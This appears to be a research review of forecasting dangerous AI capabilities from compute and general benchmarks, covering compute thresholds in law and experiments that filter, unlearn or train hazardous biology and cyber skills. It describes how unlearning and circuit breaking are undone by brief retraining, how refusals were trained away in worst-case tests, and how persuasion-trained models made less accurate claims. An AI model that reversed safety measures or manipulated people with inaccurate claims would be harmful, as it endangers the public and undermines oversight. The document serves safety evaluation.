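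S = θ × log(C) + ν

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(βS + α)))

C is training compute and S is a capability score. θ and ν differ between model families because some developers get more capability from the same compute. β and α depend on the task and are the same for every family.

Suppose that capability S is log₁₀(C) − 22 in one model family and log₁₀(C) − 21.5 in a more efficient one, and that a hacking task has β = 3 and α = −7.5. With 10²⁴ operations, a model from the first family has S = 2 and should score 18%, while one from the second has S = 2.5 and should score 50%. A forecast based on compute alone would predict the same score for both. Ten times more compute would raise the first family's score from 18% to 82%.

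Ruan and colleagues collected scores for 77 base models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

They then fitted the second equation to the 47 models that had used no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, and predicted the scores of the 30 larger ones. Other researchers had described some of the tasks, such as unscrambling words, as emergent, meaning that the ability seemed to appear suddenly at a certain scale. With this many models, the scores followed a smooth S-shaped curve, and the components predicted them much better than compute did. The researchers published their equations in May 2024 and later tested them on 20 newer models, including the largest Llama 3.1. The equations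 predicted their scores well.

Model size predicted the larger models' scores less well than the component did. This counts against Kearns's view that such a component is largely a stand-in for size. The component also reflects differences in data and training methods that neither size nor compute captures.

Ruan and colleagues used three components in their forecasts rather than assuming that one general ability is enough. Their fitted equation for predicting how well models would do as agents gave a lot of weight to the programming benchmark HumanEval. This is consistent with a mixture of general and domain-specific ability. However, they tested the agent forecasts on only GPT-4 and Claude 2, so the accuracy could be partly luck.

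Compute can predict scores well when little else changes. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports controlled training runs in which a formula fitted to small models predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was under 3 percentage points, though the fit excluded runs that scored barely above chance. Predictions are less accurate in less controlled settings. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published data and found that a straight-line law fit closely in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

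### How the forecasts turned out

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared the predictors directly. They took 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, fitted curves to the older ones, and predicted the newer ones' scores on six benchmarks. The typical error was 6.8 percentage points with the first principal component, 10.2 with compute and 14.6 with release date. With Elo ratings, which come from people's votes on which of two models answered better, the error was 8.0 points.

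Release date did worst because companies release small, cheap models alongside their best ones. It did much better when the aim was to predict only the best score at a given time, as this table of typical errors shows:

| Route to the forecast | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the benchmark | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through an Elo rating | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
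| Through the first principal component | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

Using a general score as an intermediate step nearly always improved the predictions. But few models set records, and some test periods lasted only two months, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues went from release date to Elo rating to benchmark, since most frontier models lacked published figures for compute or for all the benchmarks. They predicted scores for January 2026, once for a simple agent harness and once for the best available one:

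| Benchmark | Forecast, simple harness | Forecast, best harness | Result around the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 54% | 87% | 81% |
| Cybench (cyber) | 55% | 66% | 89%, on 35 of the 40 challenges |

The programming result comes from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The cyber result is for Claude Opus 4.5, as listed in *Cybench*, an online summary of Anthropic's figures. Anthropic left out five challenges for technical reasons. Counting all five as failures would give Opus 4.5 a score of 78%, still 12 points above the forecast.

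The forecasts of when models would reach 90% were also more accurate for SWE-bench Verified than for Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, and Mythos Preview scored 93% in April. They expected the same on Cybench in December 2026, with a 95% interval starting in April, but Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved all 35 of the Cybench challenges that Anthropic uses.

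Human forecasters made similar mistakes. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports the results of a survey about AI progress in 2025. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, which was again too high, while Cybench scores rose faster than the group expected. Epoch AI read some respondents' reasons. Some had not extended the existing trend, and others expected companies to be reluctant to publish high scores on a cyber test. So the survey doesn't show that cyber ability was inherently hard to predict.

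The curve-based forecast's errors went in opposite directions. Faster growth in general ability than expected can't explain this alone, because it would have made both forecasts too low. Cyber ability may have grown faster than general ability, as it would if it had a domain-specific part. But differences in harnesses could also explain the errors. In early 2025, developers had put far more work into harnesses for SWE-bench than for Cybench, so better harnesses could still raise Cybench scores more. The curve was also uncertain, because few models had yet done well on Cybench, so its upper part was mostly guesswork.

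The harness can greatly affect a model's score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple harness that Pimpale and colleagues used, and 62% with the best public one. The gap is 1.2 units on the logit scale, or about ten months of progress at the pace they forecast for the best scores. A forecast based on compute, date or general ability can't be more precise than this gap unless it also specifies the harness.

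### Which abilities grow with size

Scores on different benchmarks may rise at different rates as models get larger. Hardy and colleagues estimated separately how model size affects general ability and how it affects the ability specific to each benchmark, controlling for who submitted each model and how it was tuned. Each slope below is the change in ability, in the units of their statistical model, for a tenfold increase in parameters. Reliability runs from 0 to 1, and a low value means the slope varied a lot relative to the slope's own size.

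| Ability | Slope | Reliability of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| General | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| GPQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| MuSR (stories) | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| IFEval (instructions) | −0.08 | 0.39 |

Size therefore affected most benchmarks almost entirely through general ability. Knowledge was the main exception, since larger models scored higher on knowledge than their general ability predicted. This could matter for hazardous biology, because WMDP mostly tests knowledge. It is also consistent with the results for Code World Model, a fairly small model that did worse on WMDP than on problem-solving. However, the extra effect of size on knowledge is tentative, given a reliability of 0.57, and the study included no dangerous-capability tests.

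For raw benchmark scores, the reliability of the size slope was only 0.53. Reliability is β² / (β² + τ²), where β is the average slope and τ is the standard deviation of the slopes. At 0.53, the standard deviation is about 94% of the average slope, so a tenfold increase in size could produce a large gain in one setting and none in another. For general ability, the reliability was 0.97, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 18% of the average slope.

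Some of that contrast comes from how the researchers calculated the two figures. The raw-score figure includes variation between benchmarks, designs and submitters, while the other describes an ability from which they had already removed much of this variation. Hardy and colleagues warn that the two are not directly interchangeable. The contrast still matters in practice, because anyone who forecasts a single benchmark from size faces all the variation that the higher figure leaves out.

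Gains on one benchmark can also come with losses on another, as instruction tuning's opposite results on IFEval and MuSR showed. Hardy and colleagues write that larger models did slightly worse on the MuSR factor, but the slope in their table is +0.04 with almost no reliability, so there is no good evidence that size itself causes a loss.

Tuning also mattered for general ability. Models tuned for a particular domain scored 1.16 units lower on the general factor after allowing for size, about the same drop as from a tenfold reduction in size. The comparison is observational, so tuning may not have caused the difference, but models with the same parameter count can clearly differ a lot in general ability.

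### Why a smooth trend can produce a sudden danger

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the model has the same chance of success at each, and one failure ends the attempt. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the attack is the success rate per step multiplied by itself 32 times:

| Success per step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 | Chance of completing a 4-step task |
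|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% | 66% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% | 81% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% | 92% |

The same improvement looks much larger on the long task than on the short one. A developer who tested only whether the whole attack worked would see an almost harmless model and then one that succeeds half the time.

Such a jump is weak evidence of a separate cyber skill, because general ability alone could cause it. Suppose a general index predicts that a model will succeed at 97% of steps, but extra cyber skill raises the actual rate to 98%. The model's chance of completing the 32-step attack would be 52% instead of 38%. In ten attempts it would succeed about five times instead of four, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The jumps on AISI's real 32-step range are ambiguous in the same way, and scores on equally long tasks from another domain, such as a 32-step office project,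 would help to explain them.

The steps in a real attack depend on each other and vary in difficulty. If 31 steps are easy and one requires a difficult exploit, success depends almost entirely on that one, and a narrow improvement in writing exploits could make the whole attack possible. Records of where each attempt failed would help distinguish such a narrow improvement from a small improvement at every step. They would also give earlier warning, because average progress through the steps rises long before the first complete success.

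The apparent size of a jump also depends on how capability is measured. Ho and colleagues found that their single capability score predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizon fairly well, accounting for 85% of the variation. For 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62%. In their formula, a normal year's rise of 0.55 units in the score multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, so the same models' progress looks steady on the score and explosive on the time horizon.

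*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that neither picture is the true one. The spacing of ECI scores comes from the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumes, and other curves could fit the data as well. The essay points out that if time horizons were the right scale, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress combined. A sudden rise in a score may therefore be weak evidence of how much ability changed. For safety, it is more useful to ask whether the model can now complete a harmful task that earlier ones couldn't.

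### What compute leaves out

GPT-5 is the clearest case of greater ability with less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that it used less than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, though the estimate is uncertain because OpenAI hasn't published either figure. Ho and colleagues put GPT-5 at 2.65 on their capability scale and GPT-4.5 at 2.09. By their formula, that difference corresponds to a rise in time horizon from about 23 minutes to 3 hours.

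Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This also uses compute, but the effect depends heavily on which tasks the developer chooses. Training on hacking challenges could use the same amount of compute as training on mathematics and produce a quite different model. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that even older tuning methods could change scores substantially without any change in pretraining compute. The paper therefore tries to estimate the highest score that models reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, which is more relevant to safety than the average score.

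New training methods can also make forecasts based on ability less accurate. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a method that predicts models' scores on harder tests from judges' comparisons of their answers on tests that have become too easy. After calibration on earlier models, the method underestimated the mathematical ability of the reasoning models of early 2025, but it still worked for models that were simply more capable than those used for calibration. The change in training methods therefore seems to have contributed more to the underestimate than the higher level of ability did.

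Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses while answering. On the seven-step "Cooling Tower" range, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 0.1 steps with a limit of 10 million tokens and 1.4 with 100 million, according to AISI results listed by Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. The 32-step example suggests why extra attempts can help so much. A model with 90% success per step has a 3% chance of completing the attack. If it notices each failure and can try once more, with an independent chance of success, its success per step rises to 99% and its chance of completing the attack rises to 72%, even though it has learned nothing new.

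Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and capability. A developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, which gives the small model some of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. The small model's training compute does not include the compute used to train the large one.

The choice of training data may be the most direct problem with using scale to predict dangerous skills. The usual estimate of training compute depends on the number of parameters and tokens, not on what the text is about. A developer could replace a tenth of the training text with material about exploiting software without changing the estimate.

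### Persuasion depends more on later training

Persuasion could become dangerous if governments or companies used AI models to manipulate large numbers of people. It seems to depend less on scale than most of the skills discussed so far. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain and measured how far the participants' opinions moved.

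Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. Two versions of GPT-4o released months apart differed by about 3.5 points, more than the expected gain from a hundredfold increase in compute. Persuasion training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions about how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. After persuasion training, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o.

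This is better evidence than a comparison of existing models, because the researchers changed the training and instructions themselves. But persuasion may still depend on general ability, since the more persuasive models mostly worked by filling their arguments with factual claims, which takes knowledge and fluent writing. Those claims also tended to be less accurate. The result is consistent with most modern models having enough general ability to persuade, and with training strengthening their tendency to use it that way.

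The experiment measured opinions after short conversations that people had agreed to have, so it is weak evidence about whether AI could change an election. But it shows that a forecast based on compute could miss most of the variation in a skill that governments worry about.

### Compute triggers in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users, and can change the threshold as technology develops.

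By the usual estimate, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold, while training one with 120 billion parameters on the same data takes 1.08 × 10²⁵ and exceeds it. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on that data would use about a fourteenth of the threshold, so a model that small would not trigger the presumption even if it were trained for persuasion.

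A developer whose model crosses the threshold must evaluate it, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, but crossing the threshold doesn't mean that the model is dangerous. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers can show compliance through a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. The Code lists cyber-offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as areas to assess. The law therefore uses a general measure to decide which developers must test their models for these separate kinds of risk.

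California's SB 53 is similar but sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Large developers above it must publish a safety framework and face fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

### How companies combine general and domain tests

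Company frameworks rely mainly on tests of each domain. Amazon's framework, for example, requires an evaluation of offensive cyber ability regardless of what other tests find. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes quizzes, capture-the-flag challenges and attempts by human experts to misuse the model. Nova 2.0 Lite scored over 85% on the quizzes, about the same as earlier leading models, but improved by 7.5% on Cybench compared with Amazon's previous model, so the quizzes alone would have shown hardly any change.

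Comparisons of general capability still play a part in assessing danger. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the summary of evaluations required by company policy begins by stating that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already available. If an earlier model passed its safety tests and the new one is no more capable overall, there is less reason to expect a new danger.

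Opus 5 also shows the weakness of that reasoning. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model matches or beats Fable 5 on many evaluations but is weaker in cyber-offence and biological threats, partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. A general index would have overstated the danger in these two areas, leading only to some unnecessary testing. A developer who sought out such training could probably make the index understate the danger, which is a more dangerous error.

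### A cheap first screen

The best argument for a trigger based on compute or general benchmark scores is that domain tests are slow and cover only the dangers someone has thought of. A trial with human participants can take months, while companies release new models every few weeks. Ren and colleagues found that both compute and general scores correlate strongly with hazardous knowledge, as measured by the WMDP benchmark. A developer can also estimate compute before training starts, when there is still time to prepare safeguards.

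*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a compromise. Researchers would use existing human trials to fit an equation that predicts how much a model helps people do harm:

predicted uplift = β₁ × benchmark₁ + β₂ × benchmark₂ + …

They would then apply the equation to new models and run human trials only as spot checks or when the prediction exceeded a set limit. Under the proposal, each danger needs its own equation, because the benchmarks that predict biological risk may not be the ones that predict cyber risk. The main obstacle is a lack of data, since each equation has a weight for every benchmark and researchers have run very few large trials.

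How well a general screen works depends on where the threshold is. Suppose that general ability and a dangerous skill correlate at 0.9 and both follow a normal distribution. The aim is to find the 10% of models with the most dangerous skill:

| Models sent for domain tests | Most dangerous 10% that the screen misses |
|---|---|
| Top 10% in general ability | 31% |
| Top 20% | 9% |
| Top 30% | 2% |

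Even with a correlation this strong, a high threshold misses almost a third of the most dangerous models. A lower one misses few and still avoids 70% of the testing. A general trigger can therefore be useful if it is set low and used to decide which models get domain tests, but it is a poor way to decide that a model is safe.

The calculation assumes that new models resemble the ones used to estimate the correlation. A small model distilled from a leading one, or trained mainly on security data, could fall far outside that pattern, and lowering the threshold a little would not catch it. A developer would know if it had chosen training data to build such a skill, so a rule could require a cyber or biology test for any model trained for that domain, whatever its size.

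## Experiments that change one skill and leave others alone

Correlations between existing models can't show what would happen if a developer tried to change only one skill. Epoch AI describes two explanations for the dominant first dimension in benchmark scores, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep explanation, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. The contingent explanation is that models have many unrelated abilities that must be improved separately, but the scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers fund all the work at once.

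Suppose three developers spend 10, 100 and 1,000 units of effort on biology and the same amounts on cyber, and a model's skill in each subject is the base-10 logarithm of the effort spent on it. The models score 1, 2 and 3 in both subjects, so the scores correlate perfectly even though no work on biology helped with cyber. A single ability with the values 1, 2 and 3 would produce the same scores. But if the third developer cut its biology effort to 10 units, its model would score 1 in biology and still 3 in cyber. If a single ability determined both scores, they would have to stay equal.

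The history of AI includes examples of both. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned from ordinary web text and beat specialised systems at many language tasks. Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent explanation because of the distinctive scores of Claude models, but it doesn't consider those scores strong evidence. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data, which would make sense in the contingent world, but also in the deep world if practice on one kind of task improves performance on others.

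Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark and checking whether scores on it correlate with general ability. But outsiders don't know what data a model was trained on, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for it. Researchers who train their own models can avoid this problem by choosing the training data.

In a strictly deep world, a model that had read nothing about dangerous pathogens would either do about as well on them as its general ability predicts or be worse at everything. Training a model to hack would improve all its skills or none. In a contingent world, leaving out the pathogen material or training the model to hack would change only the targeted skill. The general-ability-only hypothesis is weaker than the deep explanation because it covers only models with broad training, and the loss of a few facts would not refute it.

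### Removing a subject from the training data

Data filtering means deleting text about a subject before training starts. Researchers can then compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained on that text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text related to biological threats, and *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous subjects, because its models were too small to have measurable dangerous capabilities. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) used a related method, storing each sensitive subject in a part of the model that the developer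 can delete.

| Study | Parameters | What the researchers removed | Effect on that subject | Effect on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biological threats | Down to chance on WMDP biology with the answer choices hidden | Minor, including in school and college biology |
| Chen and colleagues | "Medium" | Weapons information | WMDP accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8% | No significant drop, including in ordinary chemistry and biology |
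| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Medicine | Near chance on two medical exams | Slight drop in biology, none in other subjects |
| Roland and colleagues | 50 million to 5 billion | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, specialised code | Nearly as low as if the model had never read about it | General text prediction stayed close to that of an unfiltered model |

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that dangerous capabilities are entirely inseparable from general ability. Each group measurably, and in some cases greatly, reduced a model's knowledge of one subject, with little or no effect on most others.

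*Deep Ignorance* provides the most detailed evidence on hazardous biology. The unfiltered model scored about 50% on the public version of WMDP's biology questions, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version that never shows the model the choices together and instead measures the probability it assigns to each one. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, which is harder to pass by guessing well.

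In another experiment, the researchers added deliberately false biology to the training text. They expected this to suppress hazardous knowledge further, but the filtered models' scores often rose. They suspect that the false texts made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better. A difference of a few points on a multiple-choice test may therefore be weak evidence of what a model knows.

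O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered model kept its knowledge of harmless biology, which they tested with high-school and college biology questions. They excluded MMLU's questions on virology and medical genetics, the subjects closest to the hazard, because these overlap with WMDP. So they showed that a model can lose dangerous virology and keep school biology. They did not test whether it could also keep the virology that vaccine researchers need.

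Anthropic's filtering experiment had a smaller effect. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, and random guessing gives 25%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% drop because they measure accuracy above chance, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The difference was well outside the margins of error, which were 0.4 points for each model. But even the unfiltered model answered only about a third of the questions correctly, so the experiment is weak evidence about models that answer most of them correctly.

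Chen and colleagues could also adjust how strict the filter was. The main side effect of a very strict filter was worse performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. The 33% figure comes from one setting that reduced hazardous knowledge without significant losses elsewhere. Choosing a setting after seeing the results may make hazardous knowledge look slightly more separable from other abilities than it is.

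Rathi and Radford found a similar boundary problem in medicine. They removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, which preserved more biology knowledge for the same loss of medical knowledge. Biology knowledge still dropped slightly, but knowledge of unrelated subjects did not, which suggests that knowledge overlaps most between neighbouring subjects. This fits Thomson's idea of overlapping elements.

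Rathi and Radford estimate that their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. By the usual rule that parameters and training text should grow in proportion, that unfiltered model would have about 22 million parameters instead of 1.8 billion. The smallest model in the study had 61 million, so the estimate probably extrapolates below the tested range. Filtering whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training an unfiltered model with about 1/30 of the compute and about 330 million parameters.

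### A model with removable parts

GRAM, a method developed by Roland and colleagues, is the only one in the table that covers cybersecurity. It adds a module, a small group of extra neurons, for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on text about virology, it predicts the next word using both its general neurons and its virology module, but training changes the module more often. The developer can later delete the module to remove the knowledge stored in it.

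In the main experiment, a model with 800 million parameters was trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each sensitive subject. Deleting a subject's module removed the model's knowledge of that subject almost as well as never training on it. The modules also didn't interfere with each other. With all four active, the model predicted virology text as well as with only the virology module.

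This is close to a physical version of a bifactor model, with a general part that helps everywhere and a separate part for each domain. The resemblance exists partly because the researchers built the compartments and controlled what each one learned. An ordinary model may store the same knowledge in a much less orderly way. The experiment shows that separation is possible, but not how separate the skills are in normally trained models.

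General ability still matters after a module is removed. Across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, larger models were still better than smaller ones at the removed subjects. This is presumably because a larger model without a virology module can use grammar, ordinary biology and general reasoning to predict some of the text of a virology paper. However, the gap between having and lacking virology training widened with size. Roland and colleagues measure this gap by finding how early in its training an unfiltered model of the same size predicted virology text as well as the model without the module.

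The cyber result has a more basic limitation, which is that the researchers only measured how well the model predicted cybersecurity text. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains that the experiments did not measure performance on practical tasks. A model that predicts security articles badly might still exploit software if it is good at programming and can reason about how a program behaves.

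### Unlearning after training

Removing a skill from a finished model would be cheaper for developers than training a new model. Methods that try to do this are called unlearning. The 2024 paper that introduced WMDP also introduced RMU, an unlearning method that retrains a model so that its internal activity becomes close to random when it processes hazardous text but stays the same for ordinary text.

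Later studies found that models retained much of the hazardous knowledge that early experiments had seemed to remove. In those early experiments, WMDP scores fell while general scores mostly held up, which made hazardous knowledge seem easy to separate from everything else. O'Brien and colleagues reported that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, could consistently undo existing safeguards.

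Rathi and Radford compared RMU with filtering. The RMU model was at first much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, but it regained normal performance faster. At 1.8 billion parameters, it needed one-thirteenth as much medical text to recover as the model trained with medical words removed. RMU's disadvantage grew with model size.

*Deep Ignorance* reports a similar contrast for circuit breaking, another method applied after training. On multiple-choice questions, circuit breaking suppressed hazardous biology knowledge slightly better than filtering did. O'Brien and colleagues then trained both kinds of model further on harmless text unrelated to biology. The circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models' hazardous knowledge did not increase. That text can't have taught the models virology, so the models with circuit breaking must have kept the knowledge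 in some form.

The filtered models also resisted deliberate retraining on up to about 300 million tokens of biology text. That is little compared with the 550 billion tokens of their original training, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that a determined attacker could do more. Resistance to retraining is still a useful test of whether an experiment left a model without the knowledge, because a model that had it all along would probably recover almost at once.

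Unlearning can therefore produce a misleading biology factor, as refusals can, because part of the factor would reflect suppression that users could reverse. To measure ability, a tester would need to check how quickly the missing skill returns.

### Training for biology and cyber

If skills are separable, developers should also be able to improve one by itself. OpenAI tried to do this before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained one version to be as capable as possible in hazardous biology and another in cyber-offence. They assumed an attacker with good technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

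The biology version improved substantially on many tests. On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the expert baseline of 20%. But most of the improvement across the biology tests came from ending refusals and better use of a web browser, not from an increase in the model's own knowledge of biology.

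Targeted training had less effect on harder tasks. The version trained for biology still scored below human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had made training data specifically for that skill. It scored one point higher than o3, which had no such training, on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, but lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. Its average on SecureBio's tests was similar to o3's.

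The gains in cybersecurity were smaller still. After OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Other attempts to improve its results added at most four percentage points. The retrained model scored below o3 throughout.

Wallace and colleagues found that most of the failures came from general weaknesses: the model managed its time badly, had trouble using its tools or gave up too soon on a promising approach. Such weaknesses can limit what cyber training achieves. If a model solves 30% of challenges and general weaknesses cause four-fifths of its failures, training that eliminated every cyber-specific failure would raise its success rate to only 44%.

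This is probably the best experimental evidence that general ability limits cyber-offence, but the result has other possible explanations. The training set was small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. The model had already been trained extensively as an agent, so the easy improvements may already have been made. Every model scored zero without hints on OpenAI's simulated networks, so those tests could not detect a modest improvement. Leading models have also become much better agents since 2025, and with fewer general weaknesses holding them back, they could now gain more from the same cyber training.

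The main results also cover each retrained model only in its own domain. A stronger experiment would give both versions the same tests in cyber, biology, mathematics and long office tasks, to show whether cyber training had only improved general skill as an agent.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that neither version reached High. Their conclusion is about absolute danger, so it doesn't settle whether the skills are separate.

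Specialised training can achieve more on tests of knowledge. For example, the small security models matched most frontier models on threat-intelligence tests, although that comparison is between different models and doesn't isolate the effect of the training. Facts about threats are also easier to teach than the ability to carry out a long attack.

### A developer tries to hold cyber skill down

Anthropic's April 2026 announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, states that the company experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. The model did better than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, on a range of benchmarks, with particular gains in difficult programming work. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that it also beat Google's and OpenAI's competing models on several important tests.

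If the effort worked, it would be evidence from a frontier model that programming can improve while cyber-offence falls behind. Anthropic doesn't say how large the reduction was. It says Opus 4.7 is less capable in cyber than Claude Mythos Preview, but Opus 4.7 is also less capable in general, so we would expect this gap even without a deliberate reduction.

A fair test would compare Opus 4.7 with an otherwise identical model whose developers had not tried to limit its cyber skill. Without such a model, testers could compare Opus 4.7's cyber scores with the scores predicted from its general ability. They would need a version without the system that blocks high-risk cyber requests in the released product.

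Claude Opus 5 is newer than Claude Fable 5 and does worse on cyber and biology tests, but at least as well on many others. This is a slightly clearer sign. However, the two models may differ in many other ways, and only a controlled comparison could show how much of the gap came from Anthropic avoiding relevant training.

### Facts and the ability to use them

Filtering removes material from a model's training data, but the model may still understand that material when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on abstracts of biology papers. Models answered from memory in the closed-book version and received the relevant abstract in the open-book version. The filtered models did well on the open-book version, so they could still read and use facts that they didn't know.

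Filtering can lower a model's score on a test from memory without changing its ability to use facts. Suppose a model has the fact it needs for 80% of questions and uses it correctly 90% of the time. Ignoring lucky guesses, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. If filtering leaves it with the facts for only 10% of questions, and it still uses them correctly 90% of the time, it scores 9%. If someone then supplies every missing fact, it scores 90%.

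However, the open-book questions were an easy test of reasoning. O'Brien and colleagues designed them to be trivial for a non-expert who had read the abstract. The results show that a filtered model can find an answer in a passage, but not that it could combine twenty papers, notice that two of them conflict and work out why an experiment failed.

Biology and cyber also differed in how much web browsing helped OpenAI's retrained models. Browsing supplies missing facts, and it considerably improved the results in biology. In cyber, the model did not use the browser in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something that helped it make progress only 4% of the time. OpenAI had blocked pages containing solutions to the challenges, which removed one way browsing might have helped. But the model's failures were mostly in planning and using tools, so more information would probably not have fixed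 them.

Changing how long a model reasons can test the opposite case, because the model's stored knowledge stays fixed. Like Qwen3-32B, gpt-oss-120b gained much more from reasoning on mathematics than on knowledge questions. Its AIME 2025 score rose from 50.4% at the lowest reasoning setting to 92.5% at the highest, while its MMLU score rose only from 85.9% to 90.0%. The gains are 2.5 and 0.4 units on the logit scale, so the difference isn't just due to the MMLU score starting high.

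Hazardous biology may be easier to separate from general ability than cyber-offence is, at least on written tests, because many of the biology questions depend on specific facts that appear in relatively few documents. Breaking into a system draws on programming, persistence and general problem-solving, which developers want their models to have. Even if a filter removed known attack methods from the training text, the model might still work out some of them from documentation and experiments. This remains a hypothesis, because no experiment described here has measured a model's practical hacking ability after cyber text was removed from its training data.

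A model's willingness to produce harmful content seems to respond differently to filtering than its knowledge does. O'Brien and colleagues point to earlier studies in which removing toxic text from training did not reliably reduce this willingness. They suspect that filtering works better for precise facts than for general tendencies, which can arise without exact knowledge. A model can also learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows less about. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, those whose earlier training data left out the medical words refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests.

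### From small models to frontier models

The models in the filtering experiments were far smaller than the models that worry developers most. By the usual estimate, training one of the *Deep Ignorance* models took 6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 550 billion tokens, or about 2.3 × 10²² operations, which is roughly 1/440 of the EU AI Act's threshold.

Larger experiments are expensive, and companies have reasons not to publish them. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, says leading companies could do such work but keep quiet about their training data, partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright risks.

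OpenAI has published one comparison of models closer to the frontier. The company trained gpt-oss-120b on about half the usual amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, which has similar general ability and had no such reduction, after training both models to stop refusing. They expected o4-mini to do better in biology, but gpt-oss-120b did about as well as its general ability predicted.

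This result need not contradict the small-model experiments, because halving the amount of text is different from removing it. A fact that would normally appear a hundred times in the training data still appears fifty times after the reduction, which may be enough for a model to learn it. The result suggests that moderate differences in training data don't necessarily change the relation between general ability and biology ability. It doesn't show that removing the text entirely would fail to lower a large model's biology ability.

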